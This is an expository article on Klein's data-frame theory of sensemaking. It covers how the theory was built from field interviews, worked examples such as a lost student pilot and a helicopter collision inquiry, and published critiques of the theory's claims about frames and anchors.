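# The data-frame theory of sensemaking

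## What sensemaking is and how the theory was built from field studies

People make sense of a confusing situation by fitting what they observe (the "data") into an explanatory structure (the "frame"), such as a story or a map. The frame also affects which data they notice and how they interpret them. This is the central claim of the data-frame theory of sensemaking. The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues at Klein Associates, a research company in Ohio, developed the theory between 2001 and 2007, mostly under a contract with the US Army.

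*Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) illustrates sensemaking with Joe, a student pilot flying a small Cessna solo over Ohio. His flight plan and map showed which towns and airports he should pass. The first town looked a little too large, but he supposed it had grown since the map came out. The runway at the first airport pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the heading on the map, which did not bother him either. About half an hour into the flight, he passed another runway that was more than 45 degrees off and began to think he might be lost, although his instruments still showed him on course. He looked at the ground more carefully and noticed trees. Farmers have cleared the flat land in Ohio, so trees suggested hills, and his route should have had none. At the Ohio River, he compared the bends and the factory smokestacks with his map and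 found he was 30 to 40 miles too far east. Mechanics later discovered that his directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

Joe's planned route was his frame. It related the towns and runways to one another and set his expectations of what would come next. The runway headings and the trees were his data, the pieces of the situation he picked out and interpreted as relevant. He took an odd runway for a small flaw in the map while he still trusted the frame. When he came to doubt it, he noticed trees he'd had no reason to look for before.

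### Sensemaking and its neighbours

Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso set out the theory in full in a 2007 book chapter. In *Klein et al.*, a page of reading notes on the chapter, Matuschak quotes their shortest definition of sensemaking, "the deliberate effort to understand events." The word "deliberate" excludes the effortless recognition of a familiar face or street, though Phillips and Battaglia assume that a person has already selected a first frame subconsciously before the deliberate work starts. The effort usually begins when something surprises people and makes them doubt what they believed, and it stops when data and frame fit each other again. Hutton (2019) points out in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise* that Klein's group did not originally intend the theory to cover situations that develop as expected.

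The 2007 chapter lists eight functions of sensemaking: detecting problems, connecting scattered observations, forming explanations, anticipating trouble, projecting future states, finding points at which to act, seeing relationships, and identifying the type of problem. These cover most of what a professional does with a hard case, which raises the question of how sensemaking differs from what psychologists had already studied under other names.

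Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman took up that question in 2006, in the first of two short essays titled *Making Sense of Sensemaking*. They described sensemaking as a motivated, continuing effort to understand the connections among people, places and events in order to anticipate where these are heading and act effectively. In their view, situation awareness, comprehension and mental modelling can all play a part in that effort, but none of them is the same as sensemaking.

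Situation awareness is the state of knowing what is happening and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1995 model made the term standard in aviation and military research, divided it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting them into the near future. Sensemaking is the work of regaining this awareness when a pilot lacks some of it. Endsley made a similar distinction in a passage that Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* reproduces, where she reserved the term for a "state of knowledge" and called the process of reaching it situation assessment. Klein's group therefore disagrees with her about how the process works, not about the difference between a state and a process, which writers on sensemaking often stress. Phillips and Battaglia avoid the phrase "situation assessment" because they associate it with a series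 of stages, in which a person first takes in data and only afterwards draws inferences from them. In their view, even taking in data requires a frame, because people have to pick the data out of a stream of signals. In 2015 Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model, compared it with sensemaking and other newer accounts, and attributed the criticisms to misunderstandings.

Comprehension is a little easier to distinguish from sensemaking. Psychologists have mostly studied it with texts, diagrams and other prepared material. In such material, an author has already chosen what the reader needs, whereas nobody had marked the runways as important for Joe.

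The 2007 chapter uses "mental model" to mean a person's causal understanding of how something works. A mental model is one type of frame, alongside stories, scripts and maps, so mental modelling is narrower than sensemaking. A person can also have a mental model without doing any sensemaking, as when a mechanic has a good model of an engine for years and nothing happens that needs explaining. Klein's group came to doubt that people have complete models of complicated situations. Most of the people they studied relied on small pieces of causal or practical knowledge, like Joe's rule about trees and flat land, and combined several when needed. The group called these pieces fragmentary mental models.

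### Older ideas behind the theory

Little in the central claim was new in 2001. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people remember a story by reshaping it to fit a schema, an organised body of past experience. Jean Piaget distinguished assimilation, in which a child fits a new experience into an existing scheme, from accommodation, in which the child changes the scheme to suit the experience. Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle of 1976 is closer still to the data-frame theory, since it holds that a schema directs where a person looks and that what the person finds alters the schema. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson contributed the script, a template for a regular sequence of events. Phillips and Battaglia borrow the standard example of a restaurant visit, in which a customer expects to wait for a seat and then order drinks, appetizers and a meal.

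In computer science, Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) proposed that a machine could store knowledge of a typical situation in a "frame", a structure with slots for the details. Minsky conceded that the basic idea was "not particularly original" and placed it in the tradition of Bartlett's schema.

Piaget's concept of accommodation already dealt with how people make sense of a situation after a surprise, so Hutton goes too far in writing that no earlier psychological model had done so. Klein's group added a more detailed list of what people do with a frame when the data stop fitting it. They based the list on adults at work, many of whom had years of experience and a lot at stake.

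### Naturalistic decision making and the critical decision method

The practice of studying such people comes from naturalistic decision making, a research tradition that examines how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions. Klein, Hoffman and Militello (2016), in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition*, describe it as a community of practice, so the name does not refer to any one model. Its members objected that psychologists had based their theories of decision making largely on relative novices doing unfamiliar tasks, such as choosing between gambles. Decisions at work often involve time pressure, high stakes, too much information, and vague or conflicting goals.

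The best-known product of this community is Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of interviews with fire commanders. In this model, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar type and takes the action that usually works, without comparing it with alternatives. A later version added a branch for situations that the person cannot place or that violate expectations. The person then has to diagnose what is going on, and the model included only two ways to do so: matching patterns and building a story. Hutton presents the data-frame theory as an expansion of this branch. He also notes that researchers kept finding that the hard decisions in their interviews were judgments about what was happening, more than choices between actions. The link between the model and the theory is partly Hutton's own reconstruction, since he acknowledges that nobody had made it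 explicit before and that Klein's group developed the theory separately from the older model.

Most of the field's evidence comes from interviews, mainly ones that use the critical decision method. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, present it as a variant of the critical incident technique that John Flanagan published in 1954. They added questions about the basis of a person's judgments, such as which cues mattered and what made a case seem typical. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* says the method was invented in 1988, during the fire commander project, but it must be somewhat older, because Klein and MacGregor (1988) already review earlier applications in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report on work done between August 1986 and September 1987.

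An interviewer goes through a single real incident in four passes, or sweeps. *FOCUS*, the final report of the Army project (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), lists them as follows.

1. The interviewee identifies a complex incident from his or her own experience, one in which skill made a difference.
2. Interviewer and interviewee put the events on a timeline. This fixes the order in which information arrived and shows where the decisions fell.
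3. The interviewer returns to the decision points and asks about each in depth. Typical questions concern what the person noticed, what the person expected to happen, and what strategy he or she was following.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions. Would the person have acted differently if one detail had changed, and what would someone with less experience have missed?

The interview uses repetition because much of what experts know is tacit. A general question about how they work tends to bring out rules and procedures that any trained colleague could recite. Klein and MacGregor argue that expertise often shows only in rare problems that textbooks do not cover, so the interview starts from an unusual case. Researchers can use a set of these interviews to compile an inventory of critical cues, diagram how each person's assessment developed, and classify the strategies people used.

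The method also has weaknesses. Interviewees are relying on memory, sometimes years later, and they always know how things turned out. Interviewers look for incidents that show skill, so ordinary failures are probably scarce in the record. The theory also holds that people understand events by building stories, and an interviewer who asks for an account of an incident is asking for a story. The account's coherence may therefore come from the interview rather than from how the person understood the incident at the time.

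### The Army project of 2001 to 2004

The US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences paid for the project, which ran from June 2001 to June 2004. Army leaders often face unfamiliar situations and conflicting reports. Some are strikingly good at working out what is going on, and the Army wanted to train others to do the same. The organisational theorist Karl Weick had brought the word "sensemaking" into wide use in 1995, but he applied it mainly to organisations, and Klein's team wanted to explain how it happens in an individual's thinking.

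The team started with a model it named the Framework for Observing, Comprehending, and Understanding Situations, or FOCUS. It spent the first year testing FOCUS, but the model failed to capture important parts of sensemaking, so the team replaced it with the data-frame model. The final report describes the data-frame model but still has the earlier model's name as its title.

The replacement drew on two sources. One was an experiment with Army officers in information operations, the branch of military work that tries to influence what adversaries and local populations believe. The other was a collection of 14 incidents in which people got lost while driving. The drivers were researchers at Klein Associates who volunteered their own stories, and Sieck and colleagues call the exercise informal. Each driver described how they got lost, realised it, and "got found" again.

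This collection was small, but lost drivers suited the purpose because a driver's frame is often a literal map. It can be compared with the driver's actual location, so it is clear afterwards whether the frame was wrong. The incidents mostly shaped the team's account of how understanding fails and recovers.

The first data-frame model, from 2002, had four "facets", which could occur in different orders and did not all have to occur. In representing the situation, people pick cues out of the noise and select a frame. In elaborating the frame, they look for connections between cues and build a story, script or map, using a few cues as anchors on which the rest of the frame depends. In corrupting the frame, their understanding breaks down, as when they explain away discrepancies (known as "bending the map") or fixate on a single hypothesis. In recovering from a corrupted understanding, they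 shift to another frame and sometimes end up with richer knowledge.

In the second year the team adapted its methods to the new subject and interviewed seven experienced information operations officers. Five of these interviews used a modified critical decision method, in which the third sweep of questions traced how the officer's understanding developed instead of centring on decision points. The team asked about the mission before the incident began, what had started the officer wondering, how the officer interpreted each new piece of information, and which pieces the officer had set aside. For a week-long battle command exercise, the team devised another interview that opened by asking participants what had been hardest to figure out in the past four hours. Asking about such a recent period shortened the time between an event and its recall, but the interview yielded only three incidents,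 two of which the team considered rich examples.

The larger part of the material came from elsewhere. The team re-read records from five other projects:

- fire commanders, from a study of 1988
- nurses in neonatal intensive care, from 1991
- Navy teams in the combat information centres of ships with the Aegis weapons system, from 1992
- leaders of small infantry units in ambush exercises, from 2003
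- Army captains learning tactical thinking, also from 2003

Sieck and colleagues describe the infantry leaders as Army personnel, but Phillips and Battaglia, who had worked on the ambush study, describe them as Marine Corps lieutenants. The records ranged from short accounts of incidents to transcripts of lessons and instructors' descriptions of how trainees responded.

Each team member read one or two of the collections in full, and everyone read summaries of all the incidents. They noted what agreed with the model, what contradicted it and what it represented badly. Then they discussed their notes and revised the model. They also reviewed the research literature and asked outside specialists for criticism.

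This work identified six sensemaking activities. People elaborate a frame by adding data and detail to it, and they question it when data conflict with it. They may preserve it by discounting the conflict, compare it with another frame, seek a new frame after giving up the old one, or reframe by adopting a different frame and reinterpreting the data to fit it. Sieck and colleagues related the six activities to Piaget's assimilation and accommodation, which they treated as larger cycles containing the activities.

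The change from four facets to six activities made the division finer and also replaced a term that depended on hindsight. Only someone who knows the outcome can judge that corruption has occurred. "Preserving" describes what a person does when explaining away an odd reading, whether the frame later proves right or wrong. The six activities can therefore, at least in principle, describe a case from the point of view of the person in the middle of it. Some of the older thinking remains in the final report, where the description of preserving a frame still includes fixation errors, in which a person keeps a frame they should have discarded.

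The third year went mainly into experiments on how experts and novices differ.

### From conference paper to book chapter

The theory appeared in public before its full account was published. Klein's team wrote interim reports for the Army in 2002 and 2003. Phillips and Battaglia then presented the model, with a diagram and all six activities, at a military training and simulation conference in 2003, and referred readers to the full account, which was "in preparation". Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (2005) still lists that account as in press.

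The two essays by Klein, Moon and Hoffman came out in 2006 in a magazine for people who design intelligent systems. The first dealt with definitions and rival views. The second, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, laid out the theory and presented it as empirically grounded and a source of testable hypotheses. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* dates the theory's introduction to 2006, based on these essays, although the conference paper had appeared in 2003. The Army published the final project report in May 2007. The long-delayed chapter appeared the same year in *Expertise Out of Context*, a volume from the sixth international conference on naturalistic decision making. According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, no other theory of sensemaking has gained as much acceptance in that community.

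### The same incidents as source and as evidence

The evidence Hutton lists for the theory is the same material Klein's team used to build it: the information operations officers, the people who got lost, and the archived records on firefighters, nurses, naval teams and small-unit leaders. A model revised until it describes a set of incidents will describe those incidents, but this is little evidence that it will describe the next one. Sieck and colleagues write, carefully, that the six activities appear "necessary and sufficient" for the sensemaking they had witnessed over the three years, so their claim covers only the cases the team collected.

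The team did look for incidents that contradicted the model, and changed the model twice. The three oldest collections, on fire commanders, nurses and Navy teams, date from 1992 or earlier, well before the project began, so the interviewers could not have steered people towards the data-frame theory. But those researchers had not set out to study sensemaking, and what they recorded about it was to some extent incidental. The ambush study, by contrast, was a study of sensemaking that ran alongside the work on the model, and its researchers designed some of the scenarios to test fragmentary mental models. The people who later sorted the incidents had also developed the model, and the final report does not state how many incidents fitted the model or how far those who read the incidents agreed.

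The third-year experiments were meant to test the model more rigorously. One reanalysed first-year transcripts that had already been used to build the model. The other two used 60 new participants but mainly tested whether experts reason differently from novices, and the model could be wrong about the six activities whether or not they do.

Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay for business readers, says the theory has survived falsification for two decades. That supports the theory only if people have seriously tried to refute it. Hutton, who is sympathetic to the theory and has applied it himself, reports "limited validations" since the original work and adds that the theory's assertions draw largely on related models from other areas of psychology.

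## Data and frames: how each shapes the other

Data and frames depend on each other, but it helps to define them separately before following how they interact. Matuschak quotes the 2007 chapter's definition of a frame, "an explanatory structure that defines entities by describing their relationship to other entities." On Joe's flight, a strip of tarmac became "the first airport" because of where it lay in relation to the town he had just passed and the river he had yet to reach. Pontis and Blandford, in *Understanding “Influence”* (2015), an independent test of the theory, list four forms that a frame can take according to the chapter:

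- A story explains a chronology of events.
- A map explains location by showing distances and directions.
- A script explains the roles people play, as in a restaurant visit.
- A plan describes a sequence of intended actions.

The 2006 essay *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* adds organisational diagrams to the forms a frame can take. The list is open-ended, and the theory treats all these forms alike because they serve the same function. According to Sieck and colleagues, a frame defines the elements of a situation, describes their significance and relationships, filters out irrelevant messages while highlighting relevant ones, and reflects the wider context as well as the data. It also gives a person expectations about what will come next.

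Klein's group is less consistent about data. Gary Klein calls them "signals of events", and Phillips and Battaglia call them information elements in the environment, such as the colour of an infant's skin or the reading on a heart monitor. On both definitions, data exist before anyone looks at them. Sieck and colleagues write instead that people sample data from the available information and use their frames to define those data. In its first year, the team also asserted that there are no primitive data. The two views are compatible if a signal becomes data only when someone picks it out and interprets it as relevant. A heart monitor produces a reading whether or not a nurse looks at it, but the reading becomes data for her only when she judges it relevant to the baby's condition.

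### The loop, and whether it has a beginning

With these definitions, the interaction between data and frame goes roughly as follows.

1. A person notices one or two striking cues and treats them as anchors.
2. The anchors call up a frame that the person already knows, or the person builds one around them.
3. The frame guides where the person looks next, what the person ignores, and how he or she interprets and connects what turns up.
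4. The frame also creates expectations. New data may meet them and add detail to the frame, or violate them and cast doubt on it, which leads to the activities of keeping, testing or replacing a frame.

According to the chapter, as quoted by Pontis and Blandford, neither data nor frame comes first, because the data "elicit and help to construct the frame" while the frame defines, connects and filters the data. The account in the 2006 essay is slightly different, in that people begin with some framework, however minimal.

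Pontis and Blandford's own results favour a frame-first order. They asked 11 researchers at University College London (six master's students and five experienced staff) to think aloud while naming three influential people in human-computer interaction and three who might become influential. The participants then did the same for chemistry, which none of them knew well. Pontis and Blandford coded 16 of the 44 completed or attempted tasks in detail against the data-frame model. Participants worked out what the question meant and what would make someone influential before they began to search. One student started the chemistry task by wondering whether Marie Curie had been a chemist, then searched online for influential research in the field.

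This is weaker evidence against the chapter than it may seem, because the experimenters gave each participant a question, which already contains part of a frame, and nothing surprising had happened that needed explaining. Joe also started with a frame, since he had drawn up a flight plan before take-off. But a person who hears a crash in the next room has data before having any clear idea what to look for. Whether the data or the frame comes first probably depends on how the episode begins.

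### One tank or a whole company

The chapter's clearest example of a frame guiding a search comes from a Marine Corps exercise, which Commoncog reproduces in full. A young sergeant and his reconnaissance team were overlooking a large area of desert when he saw an enemy tank move along a trail and take cover. He reported it to headquarters. A brigadier general who had experience of armoured operations in the desert was there as an observer and spotted the same tank.

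The general knew that tanks tend not to operate alone. He looked where a second tank could watch over the first, and found one. He used the pair's location and the terrain to work out where another pair was likely to be, and found that too, although it was well camouflaged. He continued this way until he had located a whole tank company blocking a choke point. A force of that size probably had headquarters and supply units nearby, so he checked the likely places and soon spotted a hidden logistics command post.

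The sergeant and the general had the same anchor and looked at the same desert, but the sergeant reported a single tank. The general had a frame for how an armoured unit arranges itself on the ground, so he knew which patches of desert to examine and what he might find there. A shape under a camouflage net therefore became data for him, which is what Klein's group means when it says that people construct data.

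People can also construct different data from the same scene because their goals differ. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* repeats the chapter's example of a house fire. A fire commander looks for signs of how intense the fire is and whether it endangers the crew. An arson investigator watches the colour of the smoke, which may point to accelerants, and an insurance investigator looks at the extent of the damage. All three may be equally expert, so the number of frames each person has cannot fully explain why their data differ.

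The word "construct" is defensible if it means that frames strongly influence what people look for and what they make of it. Commoncog goes further, claiming that without a commitment to a frame "you will not even see the relevant data". But Joe noticed that a runway pointed the wrong way while he still believed he was on course, because his map gave him a heading to compare it with. The general did not create the second tank, and if he had found the likely positions empty, he would have had reason to doubt that a larger force was there. The theory depends on violated expectations, which could never occur if a frame fully determined what a person saw.

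The tank story is suggestive evidence at best, even for this moderate claim. It concerns two people on one occasion, and they had different jobs. A reconnaissance leader is supposed to report what he sees, and the sergeant may have suspected more than he reported. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, the chapter cites better evidence from a 1998 study of intelligence analysts by Emily Patterson and colleagues. The analysts reviewed published articles, and when the first ones they read were misleading, the rest of their analysis was often distorted because the frame they had formed at the start guided their later searches. The theory would predict this result if early anchors determine the frame and the frame then guides the search.

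### Captain B. explains a helicopter collision

In the tank example, the general kept the same frame and found more and more data to fit it. In the chapter's account of Captain B., which Commoncog also reproduces, new data kept changing the frame instead. Two helicopters had collided at night during an Army training exercise. Everyone in one died and everyone in the other survived. Captain B., who was on the battalion staff, tried to work out what had happened as information reached him.

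| Captain B.'s explanation | Anchors | Why he moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Night flying: crews were wearing night-vision goggles and one helicopter drifted into another | The accident happened at night | He learned that the weather had been bad, which seemed a more likely cause |
| Weather: the helicopters flew into cloud | Bad weather during the exercise | He learned that they had been flying below the clouds, and that one of them was carrying a sling load |
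| Sling load: the last helicopter was too heavy to slow down in time | A load hanging in a sling beneath the rear helicopter | He could not explain why the least agile helicopter had been at the back |
| Unrehearsed route: a late change of approach put the helicopters in a dangerous formation | The sling load, a shift in the wind, a riskier formation, and a U-turn that proved hard to fly | The story accounted for what he knew, so he stopped |

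The final explanation depends on how the facts connect. The original plan was to fly straight in with the sling-loaded helicopter in front, since its load had to go to the far end of the landing zone. When the wind shifted, the formation had to make a U-turn before landing, and the sling-loaded helicopter moved to the back so it could still drop the load in the same place. Nobody had rehearsed this. The lead helicopter came in fast and began the turn. The next two could not turn safely at that speed and were afraid to slow down with the heavy helicopter right behind them, so they diverted. The sling-loaded helicopter continued the turn and hit the leader.

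Captain B. dropped the first explanation because another seemed more plausible, not because any fact refuted it. In the chapter's analysis, his earlier explanations "faded away". The chapter is slightly inconsistent about the weather. In its narrative, Captain B. learns that weather was not a factor, but in the analysis that follows, weather and darkness may still have contributed.

He also considered whether the pilots were too inexperienced, since more experienced pilots should have kept a safer distance and the lead pilot had not flown much recently. He dismissed this idea when he found out that the copilot was very experienced.

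At least in the chapter's account, Captain B.'s frames did less to direct a search than the general's did, since most of the new facts reached him without his looking for them. But his frames did affect how he interpreted those facts. The sling-loaded helicopter's position at the back was puzzling only to someone who knew that such an aircraft should normally lead. Without that knowledge, he might have been content with his third explanation.

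### How many anchors a frame needs

According to the chapter, the first one or two key data elements a person encounters "sometimes serve as anchors" (quoted in Pontis and Blandford) that bring the initial frame to mind. The chapter also claims that people consider at most three or four anchors when deriving a frame, a limit Sieck and colleagues repeat, and that a person who has used a piece of data as an anchor for one frame finds it difficult to use it as an anchor for another.

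Captain B.'s explanations fit the limit. By the chapter's count, the first three had one anchor each and the last had four. But that count is the chapter's own, and the chapter gives no clear rule for separating anchors from the "other pieces of information" that it says contributed to the final story, such as the time pressure that prevented a rehearsal. The news that nobody had rehearsed the new route led to the last explanation but is not on the list of anchors, and adding it would bring the total to five.

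Participants in Pontis and Blandford's study searched for influential people using combinations of 2 to 12 indicators, such as citation counts, prizes, seminal work or membership of a prestigious institution. Pontis and Blandford treat these indicators as anchors, and 12 is well over the limit. However, the participants brought these criteria to the search, whereas Captain B.'s sling load was a fact about the case. An indicator such as "has won prizes" is closer to an empty slot in a frame than to an anchor, so the study does not really refute the claim.

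The proposed number of anchors is plausible, since the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory at once. But this support is only indirect, because a single chunk can contain a great deal and people at work can often rely on maps and notes. Sieck and colleagues "assert" the role of anchors, and their third-year experiments compared experts with novices, so they did not test how many anchors a person can use.

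The claim about reusing anchors does not clearly fit its own best example, in which the sling load anchors both the third and the fourth explanations. If these are two different frames, Captain B. reused an anchor with no obvious difficulty. If the fourth is just a fuller version of the third, he did not reuse an anchor, and he changed frames less often than the table suggests. The theory does not make clear which description is right.

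### Building a frame from fragments

People recognise some frames whole, as when a diner recognises a restaurant. In less familiar situations, they have to assemble a frame from fragmentary mental models, such as Joe's rule about trees and flat land. According to Sieck and colleagues, people can also use patterns of cues, and they combine the pieces into a "just-in-time" mental model of the situation. Phillips and Battaglia add that people sometimes borrow principles from other fields as analogies.

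Captain B.'s fragments included the ideas that night-vision goggles make it easier to drift, that a heavy load makes a helicopter slow to stop, and that the least agile aircraft should lead the formation. None of these is a general model of how helicopter formations work, and he probably didn't need one. Each fragment connected two or three facts. Together they supported a story about one particular night, but they would also help explain a different accident.

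This account explains how people can understand a situation that no one has met before, and why a person can reason well about one part of a problem and badly about another. The evidence comes mainly from the incidents themselves, but Phillips and Battaglia's training study with ten Marine lieutenants also supports it. Only highly specific knowledge carried over from one ambush scenario to the next, and the researchers attributed the lieutenants' improved performance to a richer fragmentary model of the ambush.

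None of this shows directly how people store their knowledge. An interviewee who mentions three rules may know thirty, and may even have a fairly complete model and mention only the parts relevant to the question. The researchers inferred the lieutenants' models from how well they performed. Klein's group is probably right that nobody has a complete model of a complicated situation, but it is still unclear how large and well connected the fragments are, and a large enough fragment would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mental model. The team says it "speculated" about just-in-time assembly, which seems the right word given its evidence.

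### Reasoning to a plausible explanation

A set of fragments does not yet give an explanation. To get one, a person has to guess which of the possible causes was at work. Commoncog describes this reasoning as mainly abductive. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term, gave the pattern roughly this form:

1. A surprising fact, C, is observed.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
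3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In Captain B.'s case, C was the collision and A was in turn the darkness, the weather, the sling load and the change of route. Each would have made the collision less surprising. The inferences were reasonable, but three of the four explanations were wrong or incomplete. This can happen because abduction gives a reason to suspect that an explanation is true, without the certainty of a valid deduction from true premises.

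Commoncog uses the phrase "inference to the best explanation", which is a stronger idea than Peirce's, since it requires a person to compare rival explanations and choose among them. Captain B. mostly had one explanation at a time and kept it until something better came along. Sieck and colleagues are closer to what he did. They first spoke of "quasi-logical" reasoning and later of "possibility theory", by which they mean that people identify possibilities, draw plausible inferences and make justifiable guesses. (Mathematicians use the same name for an unrelated theory of uncertainty.)

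People mix abduction with other kinds of reasoning. Captain B. dismissed the cloud explanation by something close to deduction, since being inside the clouds cannot explain a collision between helicopters flying below them. The general's guess that one tank belonged to a larger force was abductive. He then reasoned forward from how such forces deploy to where he should find the next tank. Phillips and Battaglia found upwards of 14 types of causal inference when Army officers explained streams of situation reports, including inferences from cause to effect and from effect back to cause. Only inferences from effect to cause are abductive in Peirce's sense. The variety is good evidence that abduction occurs, but it does not show that it predominates. To settle that, researchers would need to count how often people reasoned in each direction and agree on how to classify mixed cases.

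### General knowledge and beliefs about the case

So far "frame" has referred both to what the general knew about tank companies and to what he came to believe about the one in front of him. In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Simon Attfield, Bob Fields and Chris Baber object to this double use. They accept the theory's outline but want to separate generic frames, which are general knowledge, from instantiated frames, which are beliefs about the case at hand.

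Their main example is a military exercise in which analysts used intercepted radio messages to identify the units in a simulated enemy beach landing. Each analyst had a printed table of radio types, with the frequencies each type used and the level of command it served. When a report of a message arrived, the analyst compared the message's frequency with the table and crossed out every radio that could not have sent it. The analyst then did the same for call signs, using a second table. This left a few possible command levels, sometimes only one. Finally, the analyst looked for mentions of equipment in the message and checked them against a description of the enemy's command structure until only one unit fitted.

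A row in the radio table is a generic frame and would be equally useful in another exercise. The intercepted message is data. The conclusion that a particular call sign belongs to a particular unit is an instantiated frame, and it applies only to this landing. Distinguishing the two kinds of frame also clears up an ambiguity in the chapter's claim that people elaborate a frame by adding or filling slots. Adding slots makes a general concept more specific, as in going from "dog" to "border collie". Filling slots gives a fuller picture of the present situation. A person can also have one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, many people know roughly what a pyroclastic flow is but have never encountered one.

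The theory can accommodate this objection fairly easily because it already relies on the distinction between general frames and frames for a particular case. Its claim that experts have a larger repertoire of frames makes sense only for general frames, since nobody keeps a stock of beliefs about situations that have not happened yet. Its just-in-time models are about a particular case but are built from general fragments. Minsky had also allowed for both in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, where a person takes a general frame from memory and changes its details to fit reality.

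The correction still matters because it affects what a person should doubt when things go wrong. Joe's map of Ohio was accurate, but he was wrong about where he was on it, so he could keep the map and give up only his belief about his position. Captain B. kept everything he knew about sling loads and changed his story of the accident. But if a person's general knowledge is wrong and they correct only their belief about the present case, they will probably make the same mistake again. A theory that calls both the general knowledge and the belief about the present case "the frame" cannot distinguish misapplying good knowledge from having bad knowledge.

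### One frame or several

The second objection from Attfield, Fields and Baber is that people often apply several frames at once. They acknowledge that the data-frame theory seems to imply a single frame but is not committed to one. The chapter does say that people can compare up to three frames, but these are rival explanations of the same data, such as bad weather and a sling load, and a person expects to give up all but one. Attfield's group means frames that a person keeps and uses together.

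One example comes from lawyers investigating a company. They built long chronologies, mostly from emails, and drew on background knowledge at very different scales, from the typical course of a long-term contract to what happens at a single restaurant meeting. In another study, police analysts divided a crime such as human trafficking into recruiting, transport, housing, work, medical care and finance, and examined each part separately. The label "human trafficking" is accurate for the whole, but most of the analysis is done on the parts.

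Captain B.'s story can be described in the same way. It contains separate small accounts of why the wind changed the approach, why the load moved to the back, and why two helicopters diverted. The theory can cover such cases by letting frames contain smaller frames. It already partly does this, since in the theory a mental model is one type of frame and people build frames from fragmentary mental models.

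Counting frames is a harder problem, and researchers have counted them differently in two studies of nearly the same task. Pontis and Blandford concluded that every participant worked with only one frame in all 44 tasks. They described the people participants considered, such as Marie Curie, as instances of that frame, even though participants also had to make sense of chemistry, being influential and becoming influential. Attfield, Fields and Baber describe a 2016 study by Neesha Kodagoda and colleagues in which participants used a visualisation tool to identify the influential authors in an academic field. Participants judged papers partly by citation counts and used those judgments to assess the authors. Attfield's group sees at least two frames here, one for an influential paper and one for an influential author.

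The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the researchers drew the boundaries of a frame in different places. Pontis and Blandford could have counted the three concepts as three frames, and Attfield's group could have treated the influential paper as a slot in the frame for an influential author. The participants may also have been thinking in different ways, and they certainly used different tools.

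This uncertainty matters most for the theory's numerical claims. If each small frame can have its own three or four anchors, the lawyers' chronologies could rest on hundreds of emails and still stay within the limit. If the limit applies to the whole chronology, they almost certainly exceed it. The same uncertainty affects the claims that people can compare at most three frames and that they have trouble using one anchor for two frames.

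## The six activities by which a frame is kept, tested or replaced

Sieck and colleagues sort people's responses to new data into six activities, with 26 components in all. The list mixes actions such as looking for data with resources such as previous experience and results such as fixation errors. It describes failures mainly under preserving, so most of the failures in this condensed version are inferences from particular cases.

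| Activity | What sets it off | What the person does | What comes out | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborating | Gaps in the frame, or new data that fit it | Looks for data, infers more, fills in details | A fuller frame with clearer expectations | The details pile up on a wrong frame |
| Questioning | Data that conflict with the frame | Notices the mismatch and doubts the frame | A doubt to settle | The doubt comes late or never |
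| Preserving | A doubt that seems unfounded | Discounts the data or explains them away | The same frame as before | Fixation |
| Comparing | Two or more plausible frames | Tests them against the same data | A preferred frame | The right frame is not among them |
| Seeking a frame | No frame that still works | Looks for new anchors | A candidate frame | The search takes too long or finds nothing |
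| Reframing | A frame that explains the data better | Adopts it and reinterprets older data | A new understanding, often with new goals | The new frame is wrong too |

A person can skip some of these activities, repeat others or do two at once, so they are not stages. Elaborating the frame is often enough, because nothing serious contradicts it. Phillips and Battaglia add that people sometimes elaborate a frame until they recognise that a better one is available, as Captain B. did when he gave up his night-flying explanation. By their account, Joe, the student pilot over Ohio, went through every activity except comparing.

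### Elaborating the frame

Joe elaborated his frame by tracking how far he was along his planned route. Each time he matched a town on the ground with one on his map, he updated his position and what he expected to see next.

The matches were wrong because Joe was flying over towns and airports a little to the east of his route, which he took as further signs that he was in the right place. Small towns and airfields are common in Ohio, so a pilot who is slightly off course will probably see something that resembles the next item on the flight plan. A frame that predicts only a small town followed by an airport is easy to confirm. Mistakes can also build on one another, because a pilot who has misidentified one landmark uses it to work out where the next should be.

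Sieck and colleagues describe this kind of repeated misidentification under preserving, while Phillips and Battaglia place Joe's early towns under elaborating. Both descriptions fit, because Joe added to his frame when he ticked off the first town, but he also had to assume that the town had grown, which protected the frame.

### Questioning the frame

Questioning a frame means only recognising that the data do not fit it. The frame may be wrong, the data may be inaccurate, or the situation may have changed since the person formed the frame.

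Precise expectations are easier to violate than vague ones. Joe's map showed the size of towns by how much light they gave off at night, which is a poor guide to how they look on a sunny day. It gave compass headings for the runways, which made them a much better test. He began to think he might be lost when one runway was more than 45 degrees off the heading on the map.

Phillips and Battaglia write in two passages that he began to doubt his position at that point, but in a third they write that the thought did not occur to him until he saw the trees. The inconsistency is minor, but it suggests that Joe's doubt grew gradually, from no concern at the first runway to near certainty at the river. The model represents this poorly because it does not distinguish weaker from stronger questioning.

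It also does not specify how large a mismatch has to be. The second runway was a worse match than the first, but Joe had just passed another town that looked wrong, so the runway was his fourth discrepancy. He may have reacted to one large error or to several small ones together. This matters in practice because a pilot who reacts only to large errors will miss a fault that appears only as a long series of small ones.

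### Preserving the frame

After doubting a frame, a person can decide that it was right after all. Joe did this when he checked his instruments, saw that they still showed him on course and seemed to be working, and kept flying by them.

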